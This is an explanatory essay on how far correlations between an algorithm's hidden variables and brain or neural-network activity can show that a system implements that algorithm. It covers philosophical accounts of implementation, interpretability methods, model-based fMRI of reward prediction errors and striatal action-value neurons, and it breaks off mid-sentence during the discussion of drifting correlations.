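# When correlation with an algorithm's hidden variables shows that a network implements it

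## What it means to implement an algorithm, and how hidden variables are matched to activity

An algorithm is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs through a definite series of steps. Neuroscientists propose algorithms to explain how animals and people learn and decide. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of artificial neural networks, propose them to explain what a trained network does between its input and its output. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) suggest that one way to think about such networks is that training sets the network's parameters, the parameters implement an algorithm, and different parts of the network carry out different steps.

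Nobody wrote that algorithm down, so researchers have to infer it. A common way of doing so has four steps.

1. Choose an algorithm and fit it to the system's behaviour, adjusting its free settings until its outputs match the system's as closely as possible.
2. Run the fitted algorithm on the inputs that the system received and note the values of its hidden variables. A hidden variable is a quantity that an algorithm computes on the way to its output and that behaviour does not show directly, such as the reward an animal expects before it presses a lever.
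3. Search the system's activity for something that rises and falls with those values. In a brain the activity may be the firing of neurons or the signal in a scan; in an artificial network it is the activations, the numbers that the network's units hold while it runs.
4. Conclude that the system runs the algorithm.

Another laboratory can check the fit, the computed values and the correlation. The question is whether they show that the network implements the algorithm. A system that runs the algorithm will usually contain activity that tracks the hidden variables, but a system that runs something else may contain it too. The correlation is weaker evidence for the algorithm if other systems can easily produce it.

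### One function, many algorithms

A function specifies only which output goes with each input, while an algorithm also specifies the steps in between. For example, one algorithm for adding three numbers, x, y and z, adds x and y and then adds z to the result. Another adds y and z and then adds x. They give the same output on every input, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart, but the first has x + y as its hidden variable and the second has y + z.

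Two systems can give the same output for every input and still run very different algorithms. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, the philosopher Chalmers (1996) contrasts a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives with one that exhaustively tests whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. Sharkey and colleagues mention a real case, a small trained network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network used a Fourier transform, whereas a person would probably just carry.

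The three-number task also shows how a correlation can mislead. Suppose a network adds y and z first, and each input is an independent random digit from 0 to 9. The unit that holds y + z will correlate with x + y at 0.5, because both sums include y. The output unit will correlate with x + y at about 0.82. A researcher who wrongly assumed that the network adds x and y first would therefore find two units that correlate with x + y, even though the network never computes that sum.

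### Four claims of rising strength

"This activity tracks x + y" can mean several things, and much of the confusion comes from treating evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

The weakest claim is that the activity contains enough information for someone to work out x + y from it. This claim is easy to satisfy. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) gives the example of what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A sufficiently powerful decoder could identify objects from the retina's activity, but nobody concludes that the retina recognises objects. If each stage of a system receives input only from the stage before, anything a researcher can decode from a later stage is also decodable from an earlier one, because later processing cannot add information about the stimulus.

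The claim that a system uses information is stronger than the claim that the information is present, because it implies that the system's behaviour would change if the information were removed. Information can be present without being used. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a simple network in which a decoder finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output.

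A still stronger claim is that the information plays the role the algorithm gives it. The system must compute it from the right inputs and use it in the right way to compute the right later quantities. The adding network must compute x + y from x and y, then add z to get the output. If we force the sum to 9 while z is 3, the network should output 12. A system can use information without giving it that role. For example, a brain might use an expected reward to set how vigorously the animal presses a lever, but choose the lever by some other means.

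The strongest claim is that the system carries out the whole algorithm. This means that every hidden variable has a counterpart in the system that plays the same role, and that these counterparts together compute the output from the input. Even good evidence about one variable does not establish this, because many algorithms can share a variable. For example, many learning rules compute a reward prediction error (reward received minus reward expected) but use it differently.

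### A mapping that must hold under changes

Saying that a system implements an algorithm means pairing the system's states with values of the algorithm's variables. Philosophers call this pairing a mapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the oldest and loosest definition of implementation to Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s. Under that definition, a system implements an algorithm if, whenever the algorithm goes from one state to the next, the system goes from a state paired with the first to a state paired with the second.

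Putnam himself later showed how easy this is to satisfy. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti (2017), *What is a physical realization*). A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which; an open system is one that its surroundings act on. Chalmers sets out the proof for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside disturb the rock constantly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. The proof divides the seven minutes into seven equal stretches and uses s1 to s7 for the sets of states that the rock passes through in each. It then takes an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and maps "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" to A and "s2 or s4 or s6" to B. Under this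 mapping the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton of this simple type and any object whose states do not repeat.

Putnam made a more limited claim about automata that take inputs and give outputs, which a rock cannot match. He argued that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. This claim is closer to the problem that neuroscientists face. If he is right, the machine that always outputs zero implements the prime-tester, and there is no further fact about which algorithm a system runs once its behaviour is known. John Searle reached a similar result with a simpler argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 address to American philosophers, he remarked that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movement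 of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program.

Chalmers replies that the mapping describes only what actually happened, so it matches the rock to a trace, the sequence of states from a single run. An implementation has to support counterfactuals, meaning that if the system were in the state paired with A, however it got there, it would go on to a state paired with B. Putnam's construction doesn't ensure this, since a passing cloud at 12:03 could have put the rock in a different state. An automaton's rules also cover states that a given run never visits, and the rock has no counterparts for those states.

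Chalmers then shows that his first answer, which relied on counterfactuals, is not enough. An object satisfies all the counterfactual conditions for every automaton without inputs if it has a clock, meaning any part that goes reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where someone sets it. If it also has a part that records every input, and it has the right behaviour, it satisfies the conditions for automata with inputs as well. The always-zero machine, fitted with a dial and a recorder, again counts as a prime-tester. To fix this, Chalmers adds a structural condition. He describes the algorithm's state as a list of components, requires a separate physical region for each, and requires the regions to affect one another as the algorithm's rules specify under every combination of values. A false implementation can still meet this condition if every component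 stores the past of all the others, but with three components such a system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size.

Chalmers concedes that requiring each variable to occupy a separate region may be too strict, because an ordinary computer with virtual memory moves the same variable from place to place. Searle had already granted that a tighter definition could probably rule out his example of a wall that implements a program. His deeper objection was that a physical state counts as computational only relative to someone who interprets it that way. This objection bears on whether computation is an intrinsic feature of the physical world. It matters less to an experimenter, because two people who agree on a mapping between physical and computational states can test whether it still holds when they intervene on the system.

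Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the weaker thesis that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running its program. This matters to experimenters because a recording of neurons during a task is also a trace. Researchers who record and then look for a mapping usually allow only simple mappings, so they have far less freedom than Putnam took, but their evidence is of the same type.

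Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn the counterfactual requirement into an equation. They treat both the system L and the algorithm H as causal models, that is, sets of variables with a rule that computes each variable from others. One map, τ, translates states of the system into states of the algorithm. Another, ω, translates interventions on the system into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the system if, for every intervention i in an agreed set,

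τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

Implementing an algorithm means having internal states that correspond to its variables and that change and affect one another as its rules require, even under intervention. Suppose we change the system's state, let it run, and translate the result into the algorithm's variables. We must get the same result if we instead translate the change, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm.

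Their worked example is a circuit with four binary inputs. A variable B1 is 1 when the first two inputs are equal, B2 is 1 when the other two are equal, and the output is 1 when B1 equals B2. A small network can implement this with B1 spread over two units. One unit holds the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, or zero if it does not, and the other does the same with the two inputs swapped. B1 is 1 when the two units are equal, so a search for a single "B1 unit" would miss how the network stores the variable.

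The equation does not settle which interventions are legitimate, as a companion example shows. In this circuit, one unit, D1, compares the first two inputs but influences nothing, while another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. If B2 is defined as "D1 and D2 agree", the circuit translates perfectly into the original one, including the idle D1. But intervening on B1 alone then means making a coordinated change to D1 and D2. Whether the circuit implements the original algorithm depends on whether we decide to count that as a legitimate intervention. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any network maps onto any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted. This result is a modern counterpart of Putnam's rock.

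Several proposed limits have close equivalents in laboratory practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's argument that a mapping is illegitimate if someone builds it after the fact to suit the computation. Experimenters address this concern by fitting the mapping on some data and testing it on the rest. The encyclopedia also describes Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's requirement that a physical state carry no more information about the coming steps than the computational state it represents. A rock that warms through four temperatures, read as 0, 1, 0, 1, fails this requirement because its exact temperature shows which step the sequence has reached, while a 0 could be the first or third step. In a weak sense, every network is an algorithm, namely its own long list of matrix operations, so *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) reserves a stronger sense for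 networks whose computation has a much shorter description.

### How researchers match variables to activity

Most of the evidence comes from a few techniques, one of which is regression. Researchers predict measured activity from one or more regressors, each a series with one value per trial or time step. The hidden variable is one regressor, and researchers can add others for known confounds, such as the animal's movements. A reliably nonzero weight on the hidden variable means that activity tracks it even after accounting for the other regressors, but a confound left out of the regression could still explain the result.

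A probe usually works in the opposite direction. Researchers train this small model to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. A powerful probe can compute too much of the answer itself. Ivanova and colleagues cite John Hewitt and Percy Liang's demonstration that such a probe can memorise random labels. Many researchers therefore allow only linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations.

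Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several different features, as Sharkey and colleagues note of both brains and artificial networks. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers can then check whether any feature tracks the hidden variable. The autoencoder is trained without reference to that variable, which removes one source of bias, but the match is still a correlation.

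Ablation means removing or zeroing part of a system to see what changes. In brains, the equivalent is a lesion or a temporary inactivation. If behaviour changes, that is evidence that the system uses what was removed, though it may be little help in determining where or how the processing happens. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer of a language network will harm its performance even if the network processes parts of speech several layers later.

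Activation replacement is more specific, because researchers insert a different value and compare the output with the algorithm's prediction. In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from the same network's run on another input. For example, while the adding network processes 1, 2, 3, researchers can replace the activations at one location with those from its run on 4, 5, 9. The answer should be 12 if that location plays the role of x + y, and 15 if it plays the role of y + z.

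### How much a correlation should count

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for weighing all such evidence. Write the probability of a theory as odds, so that 20% becomes 1 to 4. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that a brain region runs some algorithm start at 1 to 4, and that the observed correlation has probability 0.9 if the region does run it. If the correlation has probability 0.6 without the algorithm, the ratio is 1.5, the odds rise to 1.5 to 4, and the probability that the region runs the algorithm rises from 20% to about 27%. If the correlation has probability only 0.05 without the algorithm, the ratio is 18, the odds rise to 18 to 4, and the probability rises to about 82%, even though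 the correlation is equally likely with the algorithm in both cases.

The denominator is the probability of the correlation averaged over the rival explanations, weighted by their plausibility. For example, if the theory is false, there might be a two-thirds chance that a particular confound is present, which would produce the correlation with probability 0.85, and a one-third chance of rival algorithms that would produce it with probability 0.1. The average is then 0.6. A control that cuts the confound's 0.85 to 0.025 and leaves the other figures unchanged lowers the average to 0.05. One well-chosen control can therefore be worth more than a much larger sample. The calculation also depends on how complete the list of rivals is, because an explanation that nobody has thought of contributes nothing to the average, which then comes out too low.

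Failing to find the correlation is evidence against the theory, and in the example with the weak ratio it is stronger evidence than finding the correlation would be for it. The probability of failure was 0.1 under the theory and 0.4 under the alternatives, so the odds of the theory drop from 1:4 to 1:16, a probability of about 6%.

The figures also depend on which claim is being tested. A correlation that barely favours "this region runs the algorithm" may strongly favour "information about the variable is present here", because most confounds that would undermine the first claim leave the second true. Researchers also cannot multiply the ratio by itself each time they see the correlation again. Ten more neurons that track the variable add almost no evidence if the same confound would have produced the correlation in all ten.

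## Reward prediction errors in human brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through a signal that depends on blood oxygen, in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. Older studies mostly compared conditions, for example by looking for voxels with a stronger signal when people viewed houses than faces. Such comparisons can show that an area takes part in a task, but they rarely show what its role is, as Wilson and Niv (2015) point out in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* Researchers use model-based fMRI to look for that role by searching the scans for a fitted algorithm's hidden variables. Most such studies have used algorithms that learn from reward, and the best-known hidden variable in these algorithms is the reward prediction error.

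### From choices to a map of the brain

The simplest algorithm of this kind is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which two psychologists proposed in 1972 to explain conditioning. A learner keeps an estimate V of the coming reward. On trial t it receives a reward r, computes the prediction error δ, and corrects the estimate by a fraction α of that error:

δ_t = r_t − V_t

V_{t+1} = V_t + α δ_t

The fraction α is the learning rate. With α = 1 the learner expects whatever it got last time, and with α near 0 its expectation hardly changes. *A simple solution for model comparison in bold imaging* (Erdeniz, Rohe and colleagues, 2013) uses the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and α = 0.5. Starting from an expectation of V = 0, the prediction errors are 1, −0.5, −0.25, 0.87, 0.44, 0.22 and −0.89. The first and sixth trials give the same reward, but the error on the sixth is only about a fifth as large because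 the learner by then expects 0.78.

When people choose between options, the algorithm keeps one estimate per option, and a choice rule turns these estimates into the probability of choosing each option. Researchers adjust α to maximize the probability that the algorithm gives to the person's actual choices. They then run the fitted algorithm on that person's choices and rewards to get one prediction error per trial.

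These numbers are not yet comparable with a scan, because blood flow responds several seconds after the neurons do. Researchers therefore place a spike of height δ at the moment of each reward and convolve the series with a standard blood-flow curve. This means replacing each spike with a copy of the curve, scaled to the spike's height, and adding the copies where they overlap. The result is a predicted time course, P. For each voxel they then fit

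signal = β × P + baseline + other regressors + noise,

where the other regressors cover nuisances such as head movement. Voxels in which β is reliably above zero across people make up the map of prediction errors.

In an early study, *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game*, Li, McClure and colleagues (2006) used this method on two choice tasks with different reward structures. They computed the prediction errors under two choice rules, softmax and ε-greedy. Under softmax, the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its estimated value, while ε-greedy picks the option with the highest estimated value except on a small share of trials, when it picks at random. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much dopamine, correlated with the prediction errors in both tasks and under both rules.

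Comparing wins with losses could have shown that the striatum responds to money. The fitted errors allow a more specific test, because the same payment should produce a smaller response when the person expects it. The agreement between the two choice rules may mean either that the finding is robust or that the results barely depend on which algorithm supplied the regressor.

### How little a wrong regressor costs

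Wilson and Niv worked out how far the second possibility goes. Suppose that a voxel's activity is β times a true regressor, x_g, plus noise, and that a researcher fits a different regressor, x_f. If both have mean zero and the same variance, the estimated effect is on average

estimated β = true β × ρ(x_g, x_f),

where ρ is the correlation between the two regressors. Regression recovers the part of the true regressor that the wrong one shares, so a wrong regressor that correlates with the right one at 0.9 still finds 90% of the effect.

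They then derived this correlation for prediction errors that come from the same rule with two different learning rates, α_g (true) and α_f (fitted). If rewards come from a fixed distribution and there are many trials,

ρ(δ_g, δ_f) = (α_g + α_f) × √[(2 − α_g)(2 − α_f)] ÷ [2(α_g + α_f − α_g α_f)].

With rates of 0.1 and 0.5, the top line is 0.6 × √(1.9 × 1.5), or about 1.013, and the bottom line is 2 × 0.55 = 1.1. The correlation is about 0.92, so a researcher whose learning rate is wrong by a factor of five loses 8% of the effect. The lowest possible value is 1/√2, about 0.71, which the correlation approaches when one rate is 1 and the other is close to 0. Expected values are more sensitive to the learning rate. Their formula is

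ρ(V_g, V_f) = √[α_g α_f (2 − α_g)(2 − α_f)] ÷ (α_g + α_f − α_g α_f).

| True rate | Fitted rate | Correlation of prediction errors | Correlation of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

The rates of 0.2 and 0.7 come from one of the first model-based fMRI papers, published in 2003. It reported that switching between them had little effect on its results.

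Prediction errors are insensitive to the learning rate α because most of their variation comes from the rewards, which are the same whatever the learning rate. If each reward r is an independent draw with variance σ², the expectation V depends only on earlier draws, so it is independent of the current one, and its variance settles at σ² × α/(2 − α). At α = 0.1 that is about 5% of σ², so about 95% of the variance of r − V comes from r.

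This has an awkward consequence. As one rate approaches zero the expectation freezes, and the "prediction error" becomes the reward minus a constant. The formula then gives the correlation between plain reward and the prediction error of a learner with rate a:

ρ(reward, δ) = √(1 − a/2).

For a = 0.1 this correlation is about 0.97. A region that responds to money but not to expectation would show 97% of its effect when a researcher tests it for prediction errors. Statistical significance offers little protection against this mistake. With 50 trials and a signal as strong as the noise, Wilson and Niv's formula for the t statistic, which measures how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty, gives about 6.9 for the correct regressor, reward, and 6.6 for prediction errors. Even at the minimum correlation of 0.71 it gives 4.0 for prediction errors, which is significant at the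 conventional threshold of 0.001.

The scan does contain some information about which regressor is right. Under the same assumptions, 50 trials from one person favour the true reward regressor over the prediction error by a likelihood ratio of about 3.4 on average. If the signal is 0.4 times as strong as the noise, the ratio is about 1.2. Pooling 16 similar people would raise the lower ratio to roughly 24, but only in an analysis that compares the two regressors directly. Testing the prediction error against zero does not use this information. The pooled result also requires that small errors elsewhere, such as a blood-flow curve of slightly the wrong shape, do not favour either regressor.

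### Good news for location, bad news for role

Wilson and Niv checked the theory on two existing datasets of 16 people each, repeating the regressions with learning rates from 0.01 to 1. In one experiment, people learned about five symbols, four of which each paid a fixed amount. Wilson and Niv focused on the fifth, which paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability, and on activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. The estimated effects hardly changed with the learning rate. For most people, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst rates differed by less than 2, too little to prefer one rate over the other.

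The other dataset came from a task with 300 choices among four options whose average payoffs drifted over time. The analysis looked at the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that many studies link to value. Activity there correlated significantly with prediction errors when the learning rate was low, and with expected values when the rate was higher. This switch happened because the payoffs drifted. At a low learning rate, expected values lag behind the payoffs, so the prediction errors follow the outcomes. At a higher rate, the expected values keep up and follow the outcomes themselves. A researcher could therefore have reported that the same region signals either errors or value, depending on the learning rate they chose.

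According to Wilson and Niv, researchers who want to locate learning signals need not worry much about fitting the learning rate precisely, but those who want to know whether a region carries reward, value or prediction error need more than a significant correlation. The insensitivity to learning rate depends on the quality of the data, however. The signal in the prefrontal region was about 11 times as strong as the noise, against 0.4 times in the accumbens, and the prefrontal data were good enough to suggest an average learning rate of 0.36.

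*Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* (Katahira and Toyama, 2021) describes an exception. Several studies have reported weaker responses to prediction errors in people with depression, although others found no difference. Many such studies use one learning rate for everybody because this gives more stable regressors. Katahira and Toyama simulated 20 patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 healthy people with a rate of 0.4, and gave both groups the same neural response to prediction errors. When they analysed everyone with a rate of 0.3, the patients' response appeared significantly weaker (p = 0.039).

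The error arises because a slow learner's expectations vary less than those in the shared regressor, and a fast learner's vary more. Wilson and Niv's formulas give average estimates of about 0.97 for the patients and 1.03 for the healthy group, when the true value is 1 for both. That gap is trivial when the aim is to find the striatum on a map, but it can be decisive when the finding is a difference between groups. Even fitting each person separately can produce a false difference if patients also forget values faster and the algorithm doesn't include forgetting.

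### Separating reward from expectation

Since δ = r − V, researchers can enter r and −V as two regressors instead of one. A region that carries the prediction error should have a reliably positive weight on both, whereas a reward region would have a weight only on r. Some studies enter r and δ instead, but this adds no information, because

b₁r + b₂(r − V) = (b₁ + b₂)r + b₂(−V).

It also makes the weights harder to estimate, because r and δ are nearly collinear (each is almost a rescaled copy of the other). In the seven-trial example from Erdeniz and colleagues, r and δ correlate at 0.89.

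The stricter test depends on a small, slowly varying regressor, so it is more vulnerable to a poor learning rate. Slow drift in neural activity can also be mistaken for an expectation. In Katahira and Toyama's simulation, splitting the prediction error almost tripled the size of the false difference between groups. All of the significant difference was in the weight on −V, which would average about 0.77 for the patients and 1.17 for the others.

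Using earlier rewards directly can reduce the dependence on a learning rate. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the expectation is a weighted sum of past rewards, so a prediction error should rise with the current reward and fall with the previous one. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* reports from single-neuron recordings that striatal regions encoded current and previous rewards with opposite signs, while the prefrontal regions in the study did not.

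Erdeniz and colleagues recommend comparing the reward and prediction error regressors directly. They simulated one region whose signal was 80% reward and 20% prediction error, and another with the proportions reversed. When tested alone against zero, each regressor "activated" both regions. Comparing how much of the signal each regressor explained that the other could not correctly identified the main component in both regions. Rohe and others had applied this comparison to real scans, where both variables correlated with activity in the striatum, the midbrain and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Prediction error better described activity in the striatum and midbrain, while reward better described activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex. The comparison only picks the better of two candidates, so it can still be wrong if the region carries something else.

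Leaving a relevant variable out of an analysis can change which hypotheses it supports. *Model-based fMRI giveth and taketh away* describes one team's entry in a project that had 70 teams analyse the same scans, from more than a hundred people who accepted or rejected coin-flip gambles. Using only gains and losses as regressors, the team found support for five of the project's six hypotheses about value signals in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. When it added a measure of how certain each decision was, computed from a simple model of the person's choices, only three of those five were still supported.

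### A task that pulls two algorithms apart

Changing the experiment can help more than changing the regression. Wilson and Niv show that drifting payoffs make the prediction error more sensitive to the learning rate, but usually make the value less sensitive to it. In a more ambitious design, rival algorithms predict different next choices. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) used such a design, now known as the two-step task.

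Seventeen people each completed 201 trials, which began with a choice between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second-stage pair of options 70% of the time and to the other symbol's pair 30% of the time. Participants then chose an option from that pair, with a slowly changing chance of winning money. A model-free learner strengthens choices that were followed by reward, without representing how the task works. A model-based learner (the term is unrelated to model-based fMRI) knows which pair each symbol usually leads to and plans accordingly.

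Suppose someone picks symbol A, makes the rare transition to the pair that usually follows B, and wins. The model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again. The model-based learner raises its estimate of that pair's value, say by 0.2. Since B leads to the pair 70% of the time and A only 30%, B's value rises by 0.14 and A's by 0.06, so this learner becomes more likely to pick B.

People showed both tendencies, repeating rewarded choices more often but less so after rare transitions. The best-fitting algorithm mixed the two strategies, with a median weight of 61% on model-free values. Most theories at the time attributed the ventral striatum's signal to a purely model-free system. To test this, Daw and colleagues regressed the signal on the model-free prediction error and on the model-based error minus the model-free error. If the signal were purely model-free, the difference should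 explain no additional variation. It did explain some, and its weight was larger in people whose choices relied more on planning.

The earlier correlations with model-free errors were therefore real, but they did not show that the signal was purely model-free. The new result was not conclusive either. Daw and colleagues found that activity at the start of each trial depended on the previous reward, but the interaction with rare transitions, which marks planning, was not significant on average. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that participants often misunderstand the task, and that someone who plans with a mistaken picture of it can look like a mixture of the two learners. If so, the 61% does not measure a model-free system. Researchers also dispute the striatal result, and some find no model-free errors in the striatum after correcting the analysis. The link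 with individual behaviour was found in only 17 people and may not hold generally. *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly*, a scanning study of 179 people on a variant of the task, finds that such links differ considerably between signals.

### Testing every prediction-error model at once

All these methods require someone to supply the expectation. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean avoided this by identifying conditions that any prediction-error signal must meet, whatever the person expects and however much they value the prizes. Caplin (2010) sets out these conditions in the lecture *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*. Let S(z, p) be the signal when a person receives prize z from lottery p, where a lottery is a set of prizes with known probabilities. The signal is a prediction error if one can assign a reward value to every prize and every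 lottery so that S rises with the value of the prize, falls with the value of the lottery, and is always the same when the two values are equal. Three axioms follow from this definition.

1. If prize z gives a larger signal than prize w when both come from one lottery, it does so for every lottery that can yield both.
2. If lottery p gives a larger signal than lottery q for one prize, it does so for every prize that both can yield.
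3. A prize that the person was certain to get gives the same signal whatever the prize is.

Caplin states that with only two prizes, a signal satisfies the axioms if and only if it has such a representation. A single experiment can therefore refute the whole family of prediction-error models, including those with learning rates or subjective values that nobody has tried. A pure reward signal, which is hard to identify by regression, fails the third axiom because a certain win gives a larger signal than a certain loss.

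Caplin's experiment used two prizes, winning or losing 5 dollars, and five lotteries, with winning chances of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. That makes eight combinations of prize and lottery, because the two certain lotteries have one outcome each. The researchers used 12 people's scans to estimate the average response to each combination, then checked the order of those responses. Activity in the nucleus accumbens satisfied all three axioms.

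*Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) applied the test to several brain regions. The striatum, the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex passed. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, failed, so no prediction-error model can account for its measured activity. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that it may encode salience, or how strongly an outcome demands attention. Salience breaks the second axiom because the order of the lotteries can depend on the prize. For example, a signal of pure surprise would be stronger for a win when the chance of winning was 25% than when it was 75%, but weaker for a loss.

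The conclusion about the insula applies to activity averaged over a region, and a region can fail the test even if some of its neurons would pass. *Asymmetric coding of reward prediction errors in human insula* reports recordings from electrodes inside the brain, which found intermingled populations in the insula, some responding to surprise of either sign and others specifically to positive or to negative errors.

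Some signals respond clearly to outcomes but do not behave like prediction errors. Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026), in *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, gave 29 people electric shocks with probabilities of 20, 50 or 80% after different images. Sweating, pupil size, heartbeat and breathing all distinguished a shock from its absence, but none changed steadily with the probability, whereas a prediction error would. A regression on fitted errors might well have found a correlation in all four, since the errors largely follow the outcomes. Liu and colleagues avoided that method partly because different learning models produce highly correlated errors.

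### What a region that passes might still be doing

The third axiom is the hardest to establish because it requires two responses to be equal, and a noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference. This may matter for the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which passed the axiomatic test even though reward had explained its activity better than prediction error in Rohe's comparison. The studies used different tasks, so the results need not conflict, but a region that carries mostly reward and a little expectation would produce much the same results if the third test lacked statistical power.

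A voxel also contains many neurons, and fMRI adds up their effects over seconds. If one population signals the reward and another signals minus the expectation, their sum passes all three axioms although neither population computes the difference. Caplin raises a related worry about the accumbens, where the response seemed to combine two signals with different delays and strengths. In *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012) avoided the slowness of blood flow by recording the magnetic fields of neural activity while 17 people gambled for one pound. Separate signals for the outcome and its probability appeared about 200 milliseconds after the result, and a signal that met the axioms appeared at about 320 milliseconds. This makes it less likely that the prediction error is only a blend of separate signals produced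 by slow measurement, at least in cortex, since magnetic recordings detect deep structures such as the striatum poorly.

The values that the axioms guarantee may not be beliefs and rewards in the ordinary sense. Caplin leaves that question open and suggests checking the values against people's behaviour. The scanner also does not measure dopamine, and researchers separately dispute whether dopamine carries a prediction error.

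Above all, passing does not show how the expectation arose. Participants in both gambling experiments knew the chances in advance, so they did not have to learn them. A Rescorla-Wagner learner, a planner and a person who remembers recent outcomes can all compare a reward with an expectation. Behavioural evidence now counts against Rescorla-Wagner learning as a general account of how humans learn. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) summarises the psychologist Anne Collins's case that, in some tasks, people combine a fast but limited working memory with a slow habit process that ignores outcomes, and that together these imitate reward learning without computing values. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of standard learning models with flexible neural networks, fitted them to a large set of human choices, and found that successful models needed richer memories of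 the past than a running estimate of reward. Researchers could still find voxels that track Rescorla-Wagner errors, because those errors correlate with any signal that depends mainly on the reward just received.

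## Action-value neurons in the striatum

An electrode can record from a single neuron, whereas a voxel blends the activity of many. Many laboratories have used single-neuron recordings to look for action values in the striatum. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action, such as turning left in a maze, whether or not it takes that action. Prominent studies reported that 10 to 40% of striatal neurons represent action values, depending on the significance threshold, and the idea became widely accepted. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argued that the methods used could not support these figures.

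### The standard test

The experiments typically offer two actions, whose reward probabilities stay fixed for a block of trials and then change. Researchers fit the animal's choices with Q-learning, which applies the Rescorla-Wagner rule to the value of the chosen action, Q₁ or Q₂, and leaves the other value as it was. The choice rule is softmax, so the probability of choosing action 1 is

Pr(1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(Q₁ − Q₂))),

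where β sets how strongly the difference in value drives the choice. The fitted model supplies two values for every trial, and the researchers regress each neuron's spike count on both:

spikes = b₀ + b₁Q₁ + b₂Q₂ + noise.

A weight counts as significant if its t statistic is above 2 or below −2. A neuron with exactly one significant weight counts as an action-value neuron. A neuron with two significant weights of the same sign counts as a state neuron, meaning that it responds to how good the situation is overall. If the two significant weights have opposite signs, the neuron counts as a policy neuron. The policy is the animal's probability of choosing each action, which in Q-learning depends on Q₁ − Q₂.

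Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein first tried the test on simulated neurons whose firing rate was a linear function of one action value. The test identified 42% of them, missing the others mainly because spike counts are noisy and partly because the fitted values differ a little from the true ones. Each of the two weights has a 5% probability of reaching significance by chance, so slightly under 10% of unrelated neurons should pass. Finding that 40% of recorded neurons pass therefore seems to be strong evidence that some of them represent action values.

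### Two slow series

That 10% is correct only if every trial is an independent observation. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates were unrelated to the task. Each rate began at 2.5 spikes per second and took a random step after every trial, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over an average session of 174 trials, such a rate typically drifts by about 1.3 spikes per second. They paired each neuron at random with a simulated learning session and ran the standard regression. Again, 42% passed as action-value neurons. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so a pass is no evidence that a neuron encodes an action value rather than having a rate that drifts.

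The fitted values also change slowly, because learning takes time and each block lasts about 40 trials. If a drifting neuron happens to fire more when Q₁ goes up, it will probably keep doing so for much of the block. The regression counts this as dozens of independent agreements, although it is closer to a single coincidence. The title of Harris (2020), *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, refers to such apparently significant correlations between unrelated signals.

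A standard approximation gives the size of the error. Let ρ_x be the correlation between the regressor's values on neighbouring trials and ρ_y the same for the neuron's activity, and suppose that both correlations fade by a constant factor with each further trial. When the two series are unrelated, the t statistic spreads more widely than the test assumes, by a factor of about

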